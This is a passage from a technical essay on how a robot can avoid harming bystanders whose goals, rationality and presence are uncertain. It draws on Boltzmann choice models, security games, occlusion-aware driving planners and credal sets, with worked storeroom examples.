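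Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. Researchers have chosen different ones. The most common is Boltzmann choice with a positive λ, which explains many data sets better than perfect choice but goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Other researchers add named biases to the model, such as short-sighted planning or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer the biases and preferences together. Others treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this last approach is extremely difficult to carry out and assumes that people have roughly the goals evolution selected for. They see more promise in the fact that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, which suggests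 that people already share the necessary assumptions.

The theorem is less of a problem for an agent trying to avoid harm than for one trying to serve a person's exact wishes, because the first agent can keep several explanations of the person's behaviour and protect the person under all of them. But it cannot keep every planner, because then no observation would ever rule out a goal. Requiring λ ≥ 0 and allowing for some habitual behaviour is a modest assumption, and it is enough for observations to narrow the set of goals.

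### Goal and rationality belong in one set

The evidence bears on goal and rationality together, so the designer should list pairs of a goal and a value of λ and have the robot keep or drop each pair as a unit. Working out separately which goals and which values of λ remain possible, and then combining them, brings back pairs that the evidence has already excluded.

Suppose someone is certainly in the storeroom and takes three steps west. Each step is a Boltzmann choice between west and east, with the direction the person wants worth 1 and the other worth 0. The person will then choose a door in the same way, whatever the robot does. The chances of getting through each door under each plan are the same as before, and being certain of getting through is still worth 13⅓ units. The last two columns give task reward minus harm.

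| Goal | λ | Likelihood of three steps west | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West door | 0 | 0.125 | 10 | 5.0 |
| West door | 1 | 0.391 | 10 | 4.1 |
| West door | 3 | 0.864 | 10 | 3.2 |
| East door | 0 | 0.125 | 4.0 | 7 |
| East door | 1 | 0.019 | 1.2 | 7 |
| East door | 3 | 0.0001 | −1.4 | 7 |

If the robot keeps every pair that is at least a tenth as likely as the best one, four pairs remain: the west door with any λ, and the east door with λ = 0. The worst case is 4.0 for the shortcut and 3.2 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut.

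If the robot keeps separate lists, it retains both goals and all three values of λ. Combining the lists restores the last two rows, including a person who reliably heads for the east door but has just taken three steps away from it. The likelihood of that pair is about 8,000 times lower than that of the best one, but including the pair lowers the shortcut's worst case to −1.4, so the robot takes the detour. Separate lists are safe in the sense that they never exclude a true pair that the joint list would have kept, but they make the robot unnecessarily cautious.

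The opposite shortcut, fixing λ first and then cutting the list of goals, is more dangerous. A robot that fixes λ = 3 would drop the east door after a single step west, because the odds against it are already 20 to 1. At λ = 1, the same step gives odds of less than 3 to 1.

### Fixed ranges

The simplest way to set the range is to choose a few values of λ in advance. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot that helps a person repair two machines in a small grid world. The robot does not know which machine the person wants to repair first. For each preference, the paper generates human behaviour with a "temperature", the inverse of λ, of 0 (perfect choice), 0.3 (λ of about 3.3) or 0.5 (λ of 2). It also removes any human action with a probability below 0.1.

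These people are more reliable than the values suggest. Almost every action in the task costs 2 units, so at λ = 2 an action that wastes one step is only about a fiftieth as likely as the best one, and the pruning will usually remove it. The remaining variation is mostly among nearly equal plans. More erratic people also need larger models, since every extra plausible action creates another branch. At a temperature of 0.3, a 100-node model covered the whole task under both preferences, but under one of them a 50-node model covered only 13 of the 15 steps needed.

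The lower end of a range determines how long an unlikely goal stays in the set. In the storeroom example, with an upper end of 3 and the same one-tenth rule, the east door drops out of the set at the fourth step west if the lower end is 0, and at the second if it is 1.

The worst case can lie inside the range, so testing only the two ends can miss it. Suppose that a person must make one correct choice among four directions to leave a room, where the right one is worth 1 and the others 0, and that crates in the way add a second choice of the same kind. If p is the probability of a correct choice, the crates reduce the person's chance of leaving from p to p². The loss, p − p², is 0.19 at λ = 0, rises to 0.25 at λ = 1.1 and falls to 0.11 at λ = 3. The loss is smaller at the ends because a person who moves at random would probably not have left anyway, and a reliable one walks round the crates.

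The same pattern appears in computer security. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a defender who places decoys in a network and an attacker who chooses a target by the Boltzmann rule. In one network, the defender's best achievable score was −47.3 against an attacker with λ = 0.1, −51.2 at λ = 0.5 and −48.9 as λ approached infinity. The moderately confused attacker, at λ = 0.5, did the most damage, so a robot that applies the worst-case rule to a range of λ should search the whole range.

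### Learning the coefficient while watching

A robot can also start with a wide range and narrow it as it observes. The standard early work is *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). In it, a small quadcopter shares a room with a walking person, whom it models as a Boltzmann chooser who wants to reach a goal by the shortest path. The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten logarithmically spaced values of λ and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observed movement. Between observations it evens them out slightly, so that old evidence gradually loses weight.

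Fisac and colleagues interpret λ as the robot's confidence in its own model. If a person steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model, their path looks irrational, so the estimate of λ falls and the robot's predictions spread out. The robot does not need to determine whether the person is irrational or the model is wrong, so the confounding of goal and rationality is not a problem.

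The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, which rejected any path point with an estimated collision probability above 1 per cent. They compared the learned coefficient with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

| Setting | Distance kept from the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows the goal and there are no obstacles | Similar for all three | No sacrifice of efficiency from learning |
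| A coffee spill that the robot does not know about | Learned coefficient kept further away than either fixed value | Learned coefficient was faster than either |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Learned coefficient was several seconds faster |

Surprisingly, the robot with λ fixed at 0.05 came closer to people in the spill setting, even though its predictions were the least confident. This is possibly because a very flat prediction puts little probability on any single place, so a path near the person can pass the 1 per cent test. If so, assuming very low rationality does not protect people as well as a worst-case set does. The experiment was also limited in that each replay involved one person, who could not react to the robot, and the collision estimate used only the riskiest moment of each path, which tends to underestimate the risk.

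When a bystander has several possible goals, Fisac and colleagues recommend keeping a joint belief over pairs of goal and λ. Where that is too slow, they suggest estimating the goal first and updating λ for that estimate alone, which discards the pairs in which another goal explains the movement better.

The effect of a low λ also depends on the kind of harm. A robot that only has to avoid collisions should leave more room, because the person could go anywhere. But if a robot is deciding whether to block a door, a low λ makes blocking it seem less harmful, because the person might not have used the door anyway. The second robot should therefore treat a falling λ as a possible sign that the person's goal is missing from its set.

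The 2020 journal paper *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* connected the method to reachability analysis, the study of all the states a system can reach. Heitzig and Potham (2026) proposed a richer model of the people whose power their robot protects. In this model, a person follows a habit or social norm with some probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann choice, with a λ that can vary with the situation. The robot might estimate λ from observation. The habit term covers the person who always uses the west door, and the variable λ accounts for people choosing worse when they are tired or rushed. A variable λ would also give the robot a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well.

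### Dropping only the unlikely actions

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses the model of the person only to rule out unlikely actions. The robot computes the likelihood of each action, discards those below a cut-off, and treats the rest as equally possible. It then computes the set of positions the person could reach through the remaining actions. With a cut-off of zero, the set includes every position the person could physically reach, which is safe but leaves the robot little room to move. Raising the cut-off shrinks the set.

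With this method, the robot needs only a rough estimate of λ. For two doors worth 1 and 0, a probability cut-off of 0.1 removes the worse door if λ is above ln 9 (about 2.2) and keeps it otherwise. The result is therefore the same for λ = 3 and λ = 30, and for λ = 0.5 and λ = 2.

In Bansal and colleagues' main example, the robot's model included only two possible goals for a person, who instead walked straight between them to a third. A predictor that relied on exact probabilities gave too little weight to the space between the goals, and the robot collided with the person in simulation. The cut-off predictor still counted walking straight ahead as a likely action, and the robot passed safely. Bansal and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a wheeled robot with a human participant.

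The guarantee requires that every action that is likely enough under the person's true model is also likely enough under the robot's current belief. If so, the computed set contains every position the person can reach by such actions, even if the robot's probabilities are otherwise wrong.

A cut-off that is too high undermines this condition, and the effect reinforces itself because the robot also predicts how its own belief will change as it watches. If the robot starts out 80 per cent sure of one goal and the cut-off is high, it keeps only the actions that lead towards that goal. Each of these imagined actions makes it surer of that goal, and the other goal disappears from the prediction. At a cut-off of 0.1, both goals remained in the prediction.

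Even a low cut-off on single actions can exclude an action that is likely to happen at least once during a whole walk. At λ = 3, a wrong step has a probability of just under 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 excludes it. Over 20 independent steps, the probability of at least one wrong step is about 62 per cent. If a single wrong step into the robot's path would be serious, the designer should account for the length of the walk when setting the cut-off.

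The same calculation can show how long a robot should remain cautious. In one example, a person either walks nearly straight or moves in random directions, and the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the movement is random. If the person is actually walking nearly straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90 per cent sure of that. It takes longest when the person keeps veering by 15 degrees, the least informative movement that the cut-off allows. The robot could guard against both possibilities for 11.2 seconds and then rely on its belief.

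### Near-best responses in security games

Research on security patrols offers a way to allow for imperfect choice without probabilities, and researchers have tested it on people. It models patrols as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader might be an airport police force that patrols terminals at random with published frequencies, and the follower might be an attacker who has studied those frequencies. Older methods assumed that the follower always picks a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favor.

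In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) replaced this with a set. The follower may choose any response whose value to the follower is within a margin η of the best, and the leader prepares for the one that is worst for the leader. In their introductory example, which shows the effect of the margin, the leader chooses between a and b and the follower between c and d. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

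| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader wants the follower to play d. If the leader plays a with probability x, the follower expects x from c and 2(1 − x) from d. These are equal at x = 2/3, where the leader earns 3.67 if the follower plays d but only 1.67 if the follower plays c. To rule out c with a margin of 0.5, the leader reduces x to 0.5, which guarantees 3.5. A small margin therefore protects the leader while lowering its best possible payoff only slightly. A margin of 1 lowers the guaranteed payoff to 3.33, and a margin of 2 lowers it to 3. With any larger margin, no strategy rules out c, and the guaranteed payoff falls to 2 because the leader must prepare for any response, as if it didn't know what the follower wants.

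Pita and colleagues tested strategies on 218 people, who played 2,960 games. Each player tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three pirates guarded doors at random. The design followed the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. The best strategy earned the pirates significantly more than the method then in use at the airport, which assumed that attackers choose perfectly. In some cases that method did worse than simple baselines. The best strategy combined the margin with an allowance for anchoring, the tendency to assume that all possibilities are equally likely until experience shows otherwise. The result is good evidence against assuming perfect choice, but the margin accounts for only part of the gain.

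*Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes MATCH, a later algorithm that refined the margin by guaranteeing a bound on the defender's loss if the attacker deviates from the best choice. Rahman and colleagues note that MATCH can do better than Boltzmann-based methods when the estimate of λ is poor.

A Boltzmann model with the wrong λ may still be much better than assuming perfect rationality. Using simulated attackers, Rahman and colleagues compared 36 combinations of assumed and true λ, each between 0.5 and 50, in each of four games (two networks, each with two ways of scoring its vulnerabilities). Planning for a Boltzmann attacker beat planning for a perfect one in all 144 cases, mainly because the plan for a perfect attacker left several targets equally attractive and relied on the attacker choosing the one that hurt the defender least. A Boltzmann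 attacker is equally likely to attack each of them. When Rahman and colleagues tested a plan made for λ = 2 against 18 kinds of attacker, also simulated, it won against 12, roughly tied with two, and lost narrowly to four that concentrated on the single best target, including ε-greedy ones.

The lesson about ties in attackers' choices applies directly to bystanders. If somebody in the storeroom does not mind which door they use, the robot should not assume that they will choose the one it leaves open. The margin may matter more for bystanders than for attackers. Pita and colleagues prove that it makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, because any mistake by the follower helps the leader. A bystander's mistake usually helps nobody, and a considerate robot treats the resulting harm as a loss of its own.

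All these sets also treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier fitted models for ignoring how attackers adapt after successes and failures. Bystanders also learn, so someone who has found the east door blocked twice may stop trying it. The robot should not conclude from this that they never wanted to use it.

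### How the range changes what the robot does

Heitzig and Potham give a formula that shows how strongly the assumed λ can influence a plan. A robot decides how many options, k, to leave open to a person. Each option attains a different goal, and the person makes one Boltzmann choice in which the wanted option is worth 1 and the others 0. The probability of attaining the wanted goal is

C = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + k − 1)

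More options mean more attainable goals but also more ways to go wrong. The person's power, in Heitzig and Potham's sense, is log₂(k·C^ζ). Setting its derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k ≈ (exp(λ) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, the best number is about 2 at λ = 1 and about 19 at λ = 3. A change in λ that raises the reliability of a two-way choice from 0.73 to 0.95 therefore multiplies the recommended number of options by about ten. The cost of a wrong assumption is considerable in both directions, as the person's power in bits shows. (It can be negative because the list of goals omits staying put.)

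| Options left open | True λ = 1 | True λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 6 | −0.43 | 1.94 |
| 19 | −1.61 | 2.40 |

If the robot knows only that λ is between 1 and 3, the worst-case rule depends only on λ = 1, because less reliable people have less power whenever there is a choice. This rule leaves two options open, and a reliable person loses 1.54 bits compared with the best plan for them. A rule that minimises the largest shortfall would leave six options open, and nobody would lose more than about half a bit.

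At the lower end of the range, the robot can even score harm as help. When only one door is open, the person cannot choose wrongly, and the formula gives 0 bits. Two open doors give less than 0 bits if λ is below about 0.88. At λ = 0.5, blocking a door would appear to raise the person's power by 0.37 bits. A designer can prevent this by comparing, separately for each goal, the person's prospects if the robot acts with their prospects if it waits, and giving no credit for a goal that becomes easier to attain, much as Krakovna and colleagues do for future tasks. Blocking the east door is then a loss at every λ, because the person can no longer reach the east goal and the robot gets no credit for making the west goal easier.

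A robot that can speak to the person can also deal with mistakes by asking for confirmation before it acts. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and a robot that starts again if the answers conflict. Each question takes time, which they represent by a discount factor of 0.99. At ε = 0.1, acting on the first answer gives a discounted probability of 0.89 that the person gets what they want. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly. At ε = 0.01 the robot should act on the first answer, and at ε = 0.3 it should ask for confirmation twice. When ε is close to one half it should again act on the first answer, because an answer that is wrong almost half the time carries hardly any information, and asking for another only adds delay.

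## Allowing for bystanders who may or may not be there

The storeroom table gives an empty room a probability of 0.70. Without that row, the robot would assume that somebody is always there and keep guarding against people who left long ago. If it instead assumed the room was empty until it saw someone, it would treat every blind spot as empty. The robot therefore needs the row, and should raise or lower the row's probability as it gets evidence.

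Under the worst-case rule, the empty-room row never changes the choice of plan by itself. No plan does harm in an empty room, so each plan's minimum is the same with or without the row. The row is included so that probability can move to it from the other rows when the robot looks and finds nothing.

The robot has to consider whether anyone is there now, how many people there are, and who may arrive after it has acted. Its sensors help it detect people who are already there, but they provide almost no information about who may arrive later.

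### What an empty look is worth

Let p be the probability that someone is there and m the probability that the sensor misses a person who is there. Suppose also that the sensor never reports a person who isn't. If it reports nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(someone is there, given that nothing was seen) = p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

With p = 0.30 and a sensor that misses 10 per cent of people, the probability that someone is present after one empty look is 0.03/0.73, or about 0.04. A second, independent empty look multiplies the chance of a miss by another 0.1, which lowers the probability of presence to 0.003/0.703, or about 0.004. The first empty look raises the shortcut's expected value from 8.12 to 9.74. Its worst case stays at −10, because no number of empty looks brings the probability of presence to zero.

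The figure of 0.004 is correct only if the two misses have separate causes. If shelves hide a person from the sensor on the first look, they will also hide that person on a second look from the same spot. The table shows the probability that someone is there under different assumptions about why the sensor misses 10 per cent of people.

| Empty looks | All misses are random | Half come from a blind spot | All come from a blind spot |
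|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Two | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.041 |
| Ten | almost 0 | 0.021 | 0.041 |

In the middle case, looking again from the same position soon becomes useless. After two looks, 95 per cent of the remaining probability of presence is in the blind spot, so the robot should move and check from another angle.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how much this kind of dependence can matter. Two ships listened for the locator beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. To decide later how much weight to give that silence, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8, and the chance that the ships would detect a working beacon within range at 0.9. If the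 beacons fail independently, the chance of detecting at least one is 0.92. If they survive or fail together, it is 0.72. Stone and colleagues used a weighted average of 0.77.

The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, and both beacons had probably failed. An alternative map that assumed the beacons had not worked gave the location a high probability. Welsh (2014), in a published *Discussion* of the paper, pointed out that searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as empty because somebody had already searched it. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have computed a joint distribution over the wreck's position and beacon failure. The robot's equivalent is a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a person's position with whether the sensor works there.

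Stone and colleagues were more cautious about another failed search, in which aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days. This seemed so unlikely that they assigned a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. Even a location that the search should have covered perfectly therefore kept at least 70 per cent of its weight before rescaling. A robot can likewise reserve some probability for unknown faults.

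### How many people there are

Suppose the storeroom has 20 places where a person could be, and after the robot looks and sees no one, each still has a 0.04 probability of containing someone. If the places are independent, the chance that someone is in at least one of them is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 0.56. A rule that drops every hypothesis with a probability below 0.05, applied place by place, would drop all 20 and leave the robot certain that the room is empty, even though someone is more likely than not to be there.

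The mistake can change the decision. Suppose a plan earns 10 but does 12 units of harm to each person in any of the 20 places. The expected number of people is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the expected harm is 9.6 and the plan is worth 0.4. After the place-by-place cut, it appears to be worth 10. The robot should apply the threshold to the event "someone is in the room", or add up the harm before dropping anything.

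Independence affects the chance that anyone is there more than it affects the expected harm. The expected number of people is 0.8 however their positions are related, but the chance that at least one person is there could be as low as 0.04, if people only come as a group that fills every place, or as high as 0.80, if there is never more than one person.

A formula based only on the worst-off individual also leaves out this accumulation. Alamdari and colleagues suggest, as one option, rewarding the acting agent according to the lowest expected return among the other agents, which is meant to be fair to individuals. If absence counts as a return of 0, each possible person in the example has an expected loss of 0.48, so the plan seems to be worth 9.52. This makes the formula a poor guide when many people each have a small chance of being harmed.

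Listing every combination is rarely practical. Twenty places that are each empty or occupied give 1,048,576 combinations, or 3.5 billion if each occupant may want either of two doors. The worst case is also extreme, with 20 people suffering 240 units of harm in total. A designer who uses the worst-case rule must therefore limit the assumed number of people, and this limit may affect the robot's choice more than any assumption about their goals.

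### Assumed road users

Engineers of automated cars have worked on hidden bystanders more than anyone else, because a parked truck can conceal a pedestrian until it is too late to brake. One common method, set-based prediction, needs no probability of presence:

1. Treat every place outside the car's view as possibly occupied by a road user moving at any permitted speed.
2. Compute every position that such a road user could reach by the next moment.
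3. Remove the positions that the car can now see to be empty.
4. Repeat the calculation with the positions that remain.

A stretch of road that the car has just seen to be empty thus counts as clear until somebody could have driven or walked into it. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, use these sets in a planner that does not always drive as if someone were about to appear. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest cost if no hidden road user emerges, but accepts a trajectory only if the car can still fall back on a manoeuvre, such as braking, that avoids every position a hidden road user could reach.

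Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car approaching a crest that shortens its view from 50 metres to 15. At its target speed of 15 metres per second, with braking limited to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. A planner that ignored hidden road users could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. When they added a safety filter to this planner, a separate check that overrides unsafe plans, the car made an emergency stop whether or not anything was there. Their own planner slowed down early, so the filter never intervened. The demonstration covers only one lane and one kind of obstacle, and the guarantee assumes perfect perception within the car's view and hidden road users who obey the rules.

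In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) also plan a fallback alongside the main trajectory. They limit the car's speed based on the positions that "phantom vehicles" could reach, and tested the method in simulation and at real intersections.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures the drawbacks of such caution in a driving simulator. Pedestrians stepped out from behind a parked truck at random times and crossed at 1 metre per second. The results below are for a car that started 120 metres away at 6 metres per second, with 50 trials per method.

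| Method | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 74% | 9.3 s |
| Driving model trained on expert data | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Keep the estimated risk below 5% | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Always stop at the intersection | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Assume a hidden pedestrian | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Brake whenever any risk remains | 98% | 31.4 s |

Limiting the risk to 5 per cent was as safe as braking whenever there was any risk, and took a quarter less time. However, this method estimated its risks from the same distribution of pedestrian arrivals that Wang and colleagues used in the test, which a car on a real street would not know. With 50 trials, one collision also changes the collision rate by two percentage points, so small differences in that rate mean little.

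The method that assumed a hidden pedestrian allowed for walking speeds of up to 1 metre per second, so its set contained the true bystander. It still did worse than one might expect, and Wang and colleagues attribute its collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion. Including the bystander in the set is therefore not enough if the agent mispredicts the effects of its own actions.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

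A set of possible hidden road users needs limits on what they can do, and industry standards try to fix these limits in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They require that a car never cause an accident and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not require that it never be in an accident, since a car boxed in by others cannot stop them from hitting it. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, for example, a distance is safe if both could speed up at an assumed maximum rate during a response time, then brake at an assumed minimum rate, and still not collide. They leave these values to discussion with regulators, and warn that over-defensive driving would confuse other drivers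 and block traffic.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) adopted the idea of reasonable assumptions in its standard 2846. An IEEE overview (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers several traffic scenarios, including an intersection with hidden road users, and lists the properties that a safety model must bound in each, such as speed, braking and changes of direction.

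The choice of values makes a large difference. In the literature that IEEE reviewed, top speeds for pedestrians range from 1.8 metres per second for walking to 12.4 for running, which is about as fast as the world's best sprinters. In two seconds, a hidden pedestrian could cover 3.6 metres at the lower speed and 24.8 at the higher one. A car that allowed for the higher speed behind every parked truck would have to drive very slowly in a city.

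In a May status report, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment extending the standard to more scenarios and road users, and listed a guide to applying the standard that was published in April 2025. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, so pedestrians have no vote on what counts as foreseeable. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. The scope statement on IEEE's page *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety* excludes errors of perception and prediction, so the standard does not cover a sensor that misses one person in ten.

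Foreseeability also depends on the place and time. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Its *ODI Resume* (2026) mentions the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles nearby. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before impact and that, by Waymo's own model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour.

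Waymo's comparison covers how the car reacted after it detected the child, but the regulator is also asking how fast the car should have been going before then. In the storeroom calculation, looking and seeing no one lowers the probability that someone is there from 0.30 to 0.04. If the prior is 0.80, as it might be next to a school at drop-off time, the same observation lowers it only to 0.29. A fixed rule for all streets would not account for that difference.

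### People who arrive later

The robot may leave the crates in front of a door long after it has gone. In the two-stage setting of *Be Considerate*, where others act only after the agent has finished, later arrivals may be the only people affected. Suppose people enter the storeroom at random, on average once every eight hours. The chance that at least one person comes in within t hours is

1 − exp(−t/8)

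The probability that someone arrives while the crates are there is 0.12 if they stay for one hour and 0.95 if they stay for a day. Two careful looks may reduce the probability that someone is there now to 0.004, but they don't change the probability that someone will arrive later. For plans with lasting effects, the hypothesis "nobody is there" should therefore become "nobody will be there before the effects end", which is often much less likely. Putting the crates back within an hour would protect later visitors better than any amount of looking.

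### Teams whose members come and go

Researchers have modeled changing numbers of agents in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never trained with. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) calls an environment closed if the number of teammates is fixed and open if the agent has to adapt to a changing number. In the experiments in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020), each teammate in a hunting game called Wolfpack stays for 25 to 35 time steps, then leaves for 15 to 25 and waits to return. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses the same schedule.

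These models also need an upper limit on the number of agents. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), environments held at most three agents in training and five in testing, except in a combat game called FortAttack, where the limits were six and ten. This is a useful test of whether an agent can cope with more agents than it trained with, although the number is still limited. In FortAttack, an agent leaves only when an opponent shoots it, so the number of agents depends on their actions. Similarly, an agent that blocks a storeroom door can change who comes in.

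Recent evidence on open teams is limited. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for systems in which agents, tasks or abilities change over time. Eight teams registered, but only one submitted an entry, for a ride-sharing task in which new passengers appear while the set of drivers stays the same. The entry completed an average of 13.6 rides per episode, compared with 15.4 for the best simple greedy rule. The contest therefore produced no new results on agents that enter and leave. For language-model systems, *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, found that 42 of 44 works evaluated systems with fixed membership. The other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator.

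### Who counts as a bystander

Even when a sensor detects a body behind the shelves, the designer still has to decide whether that body's interests matter. Sources differ on whom or what to include. IEEE's overview lists pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, with no separate entry for animals. Alamdari and colleagues go much further and include "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways" among the others that an agent should consider. They also allow a separate caring coefficient for each agent, so a designer can include a being without giving it the same weight as a person.

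Heitzig and Potham count only humans, and acknowledge that their approach is likely to face problems of population ethics and of who counts as human when they apply it on a large scale. Their formula for combining the power of several people shows why the boundary matters:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), summed over all people

Here I is a person's individual power in bits, and ξ > 0 sets how much extra weight the formula gives to people with little power. With ξ = 1, one person with 1.39 bits gives a total of 1.39. Adding a second person with the same power lowers the total to 0.39, although nobody has lost any power. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by fixing the set of people in advance. If a designer counted only the people currently in the room, the robot would gain one bit by keeping the second person out.

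Fixing the set in advance is harder when it includes people who are not yet present. Someone who will visit the storeroom tomorrow already exists and has an interest in a clear door, so there is a strong case for counting that person. It is much less clear how to treat people whose existence depends on what the agent does, and none of these methods resolves this.

A designer who doubts whether a being's interests matter can express the doubt as a probability or as a weight. If the robot maximises expected value, a probability of 0.1 that a raccoon's interests matter has the same effect as certainty that they matter with a weight of 0.1. A robot that follows the worst-case rule ignores how small a probability is, so a weight represents the doubt better for that robot.

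## Using sets of probabilities when no single prior is justified

The worst-case rule doesn't account for how likely each row of the storeroom table is, while expected value requires an exact probability for every row. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over the same hypotheses, offers a compromise. The robot takes the worst case over the distributions instead of over the hypotheses. Levi (1985) requires the set to be convex in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them.

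The lower expectation of a plan π is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it:

min Σ p(m)·U(π, m), over all p in the credal set

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution. A plan's lower expectation is its expected value according to the most pessimistic member, and its upper expectation is its expected value according to the most optimistic member.

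The extreme points of the set are the distributions that are not averages of other members. Expected value is a weighted sum of probabilities, so its minimum over the set always occurs at an extreme point, and a computer needs to check only those points. If the set contains every distribution over the four storeroom hypotheses, the extreme points are the four distributions that give one hypothesis probability 1, and the lower expectation is the worst-case value. If the set contains a single distribution, the lower expectation is the ordinary expected value.

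Suppose that the only hypotheses are "nobody is there" and "someone wants the east door", and that the second has probability p. The shortcut's expected value is 10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p and the detour's is 7 for any p, so the two plans tie at p = 0.25. If the set of values for p runs from 0.05 to 0.20, the shortcut's lower expectation is 7.6 and the robot takes it. If the set runs from 0.05 to 0.40, the shortcut's lower expectation is 5.2 and the robot takes the detour.

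Levi prefers a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. He calls such options "E-admissible". With the range up to 0.40, the shortcut and the detour are E-admissible, but waiting is not. The agent may choose either of the two, or apply a further test such as comparing their worst outcomes, which would favour the detour.

### The case for a set

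The figure of 0.14 for the east door might come from a year of door records, or somebody might have made it up to complete the table. A robot with a single prior would make the same choice now in both cases. As Bayesians point out, the difference does affect how the robot learns, because a well-supported probability changes less when new evidence arrives.

Levi distinguishes two reasons for giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A person may have a definite probability that nobody can measure exactly, which Levi calls imprecision. Alternatively, the evidence may not justify any definite probability, which Levi calls indeterminacy, and then a single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for a being with perfect self-knowledge. A Bayesian can accept imprecision and act on the best estimate, but cannot accept indeterminacy. A robot has no hidden opinion to measure,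 because its probabilities are whatever its designer enters, so the dispute in its case is about whether the evidence justifies a single number.

The best-known argument for using sets of probabilities comes from Daniel Ellsberg's urns. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe a version with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever the colour. No single prior fits this preference, because it would have to give both red and black a probability below one half in urn B. A set of priors that allows any proportion fits it if bets are ranked by their lowest expected payoff, which is $0 for urn B and $50 for urn A.

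Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences follow the lower expectation of some closed, convex set exactly when they meet a short list of conditions. Most of the conditions are standard, such as being able to rank any two options. Two are more distinctive:

- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome does not change their ranking.
- Uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B, for example, gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds.

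The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it doesn't show which set a designer should use, because it derives the set from preferences that somebody already has.

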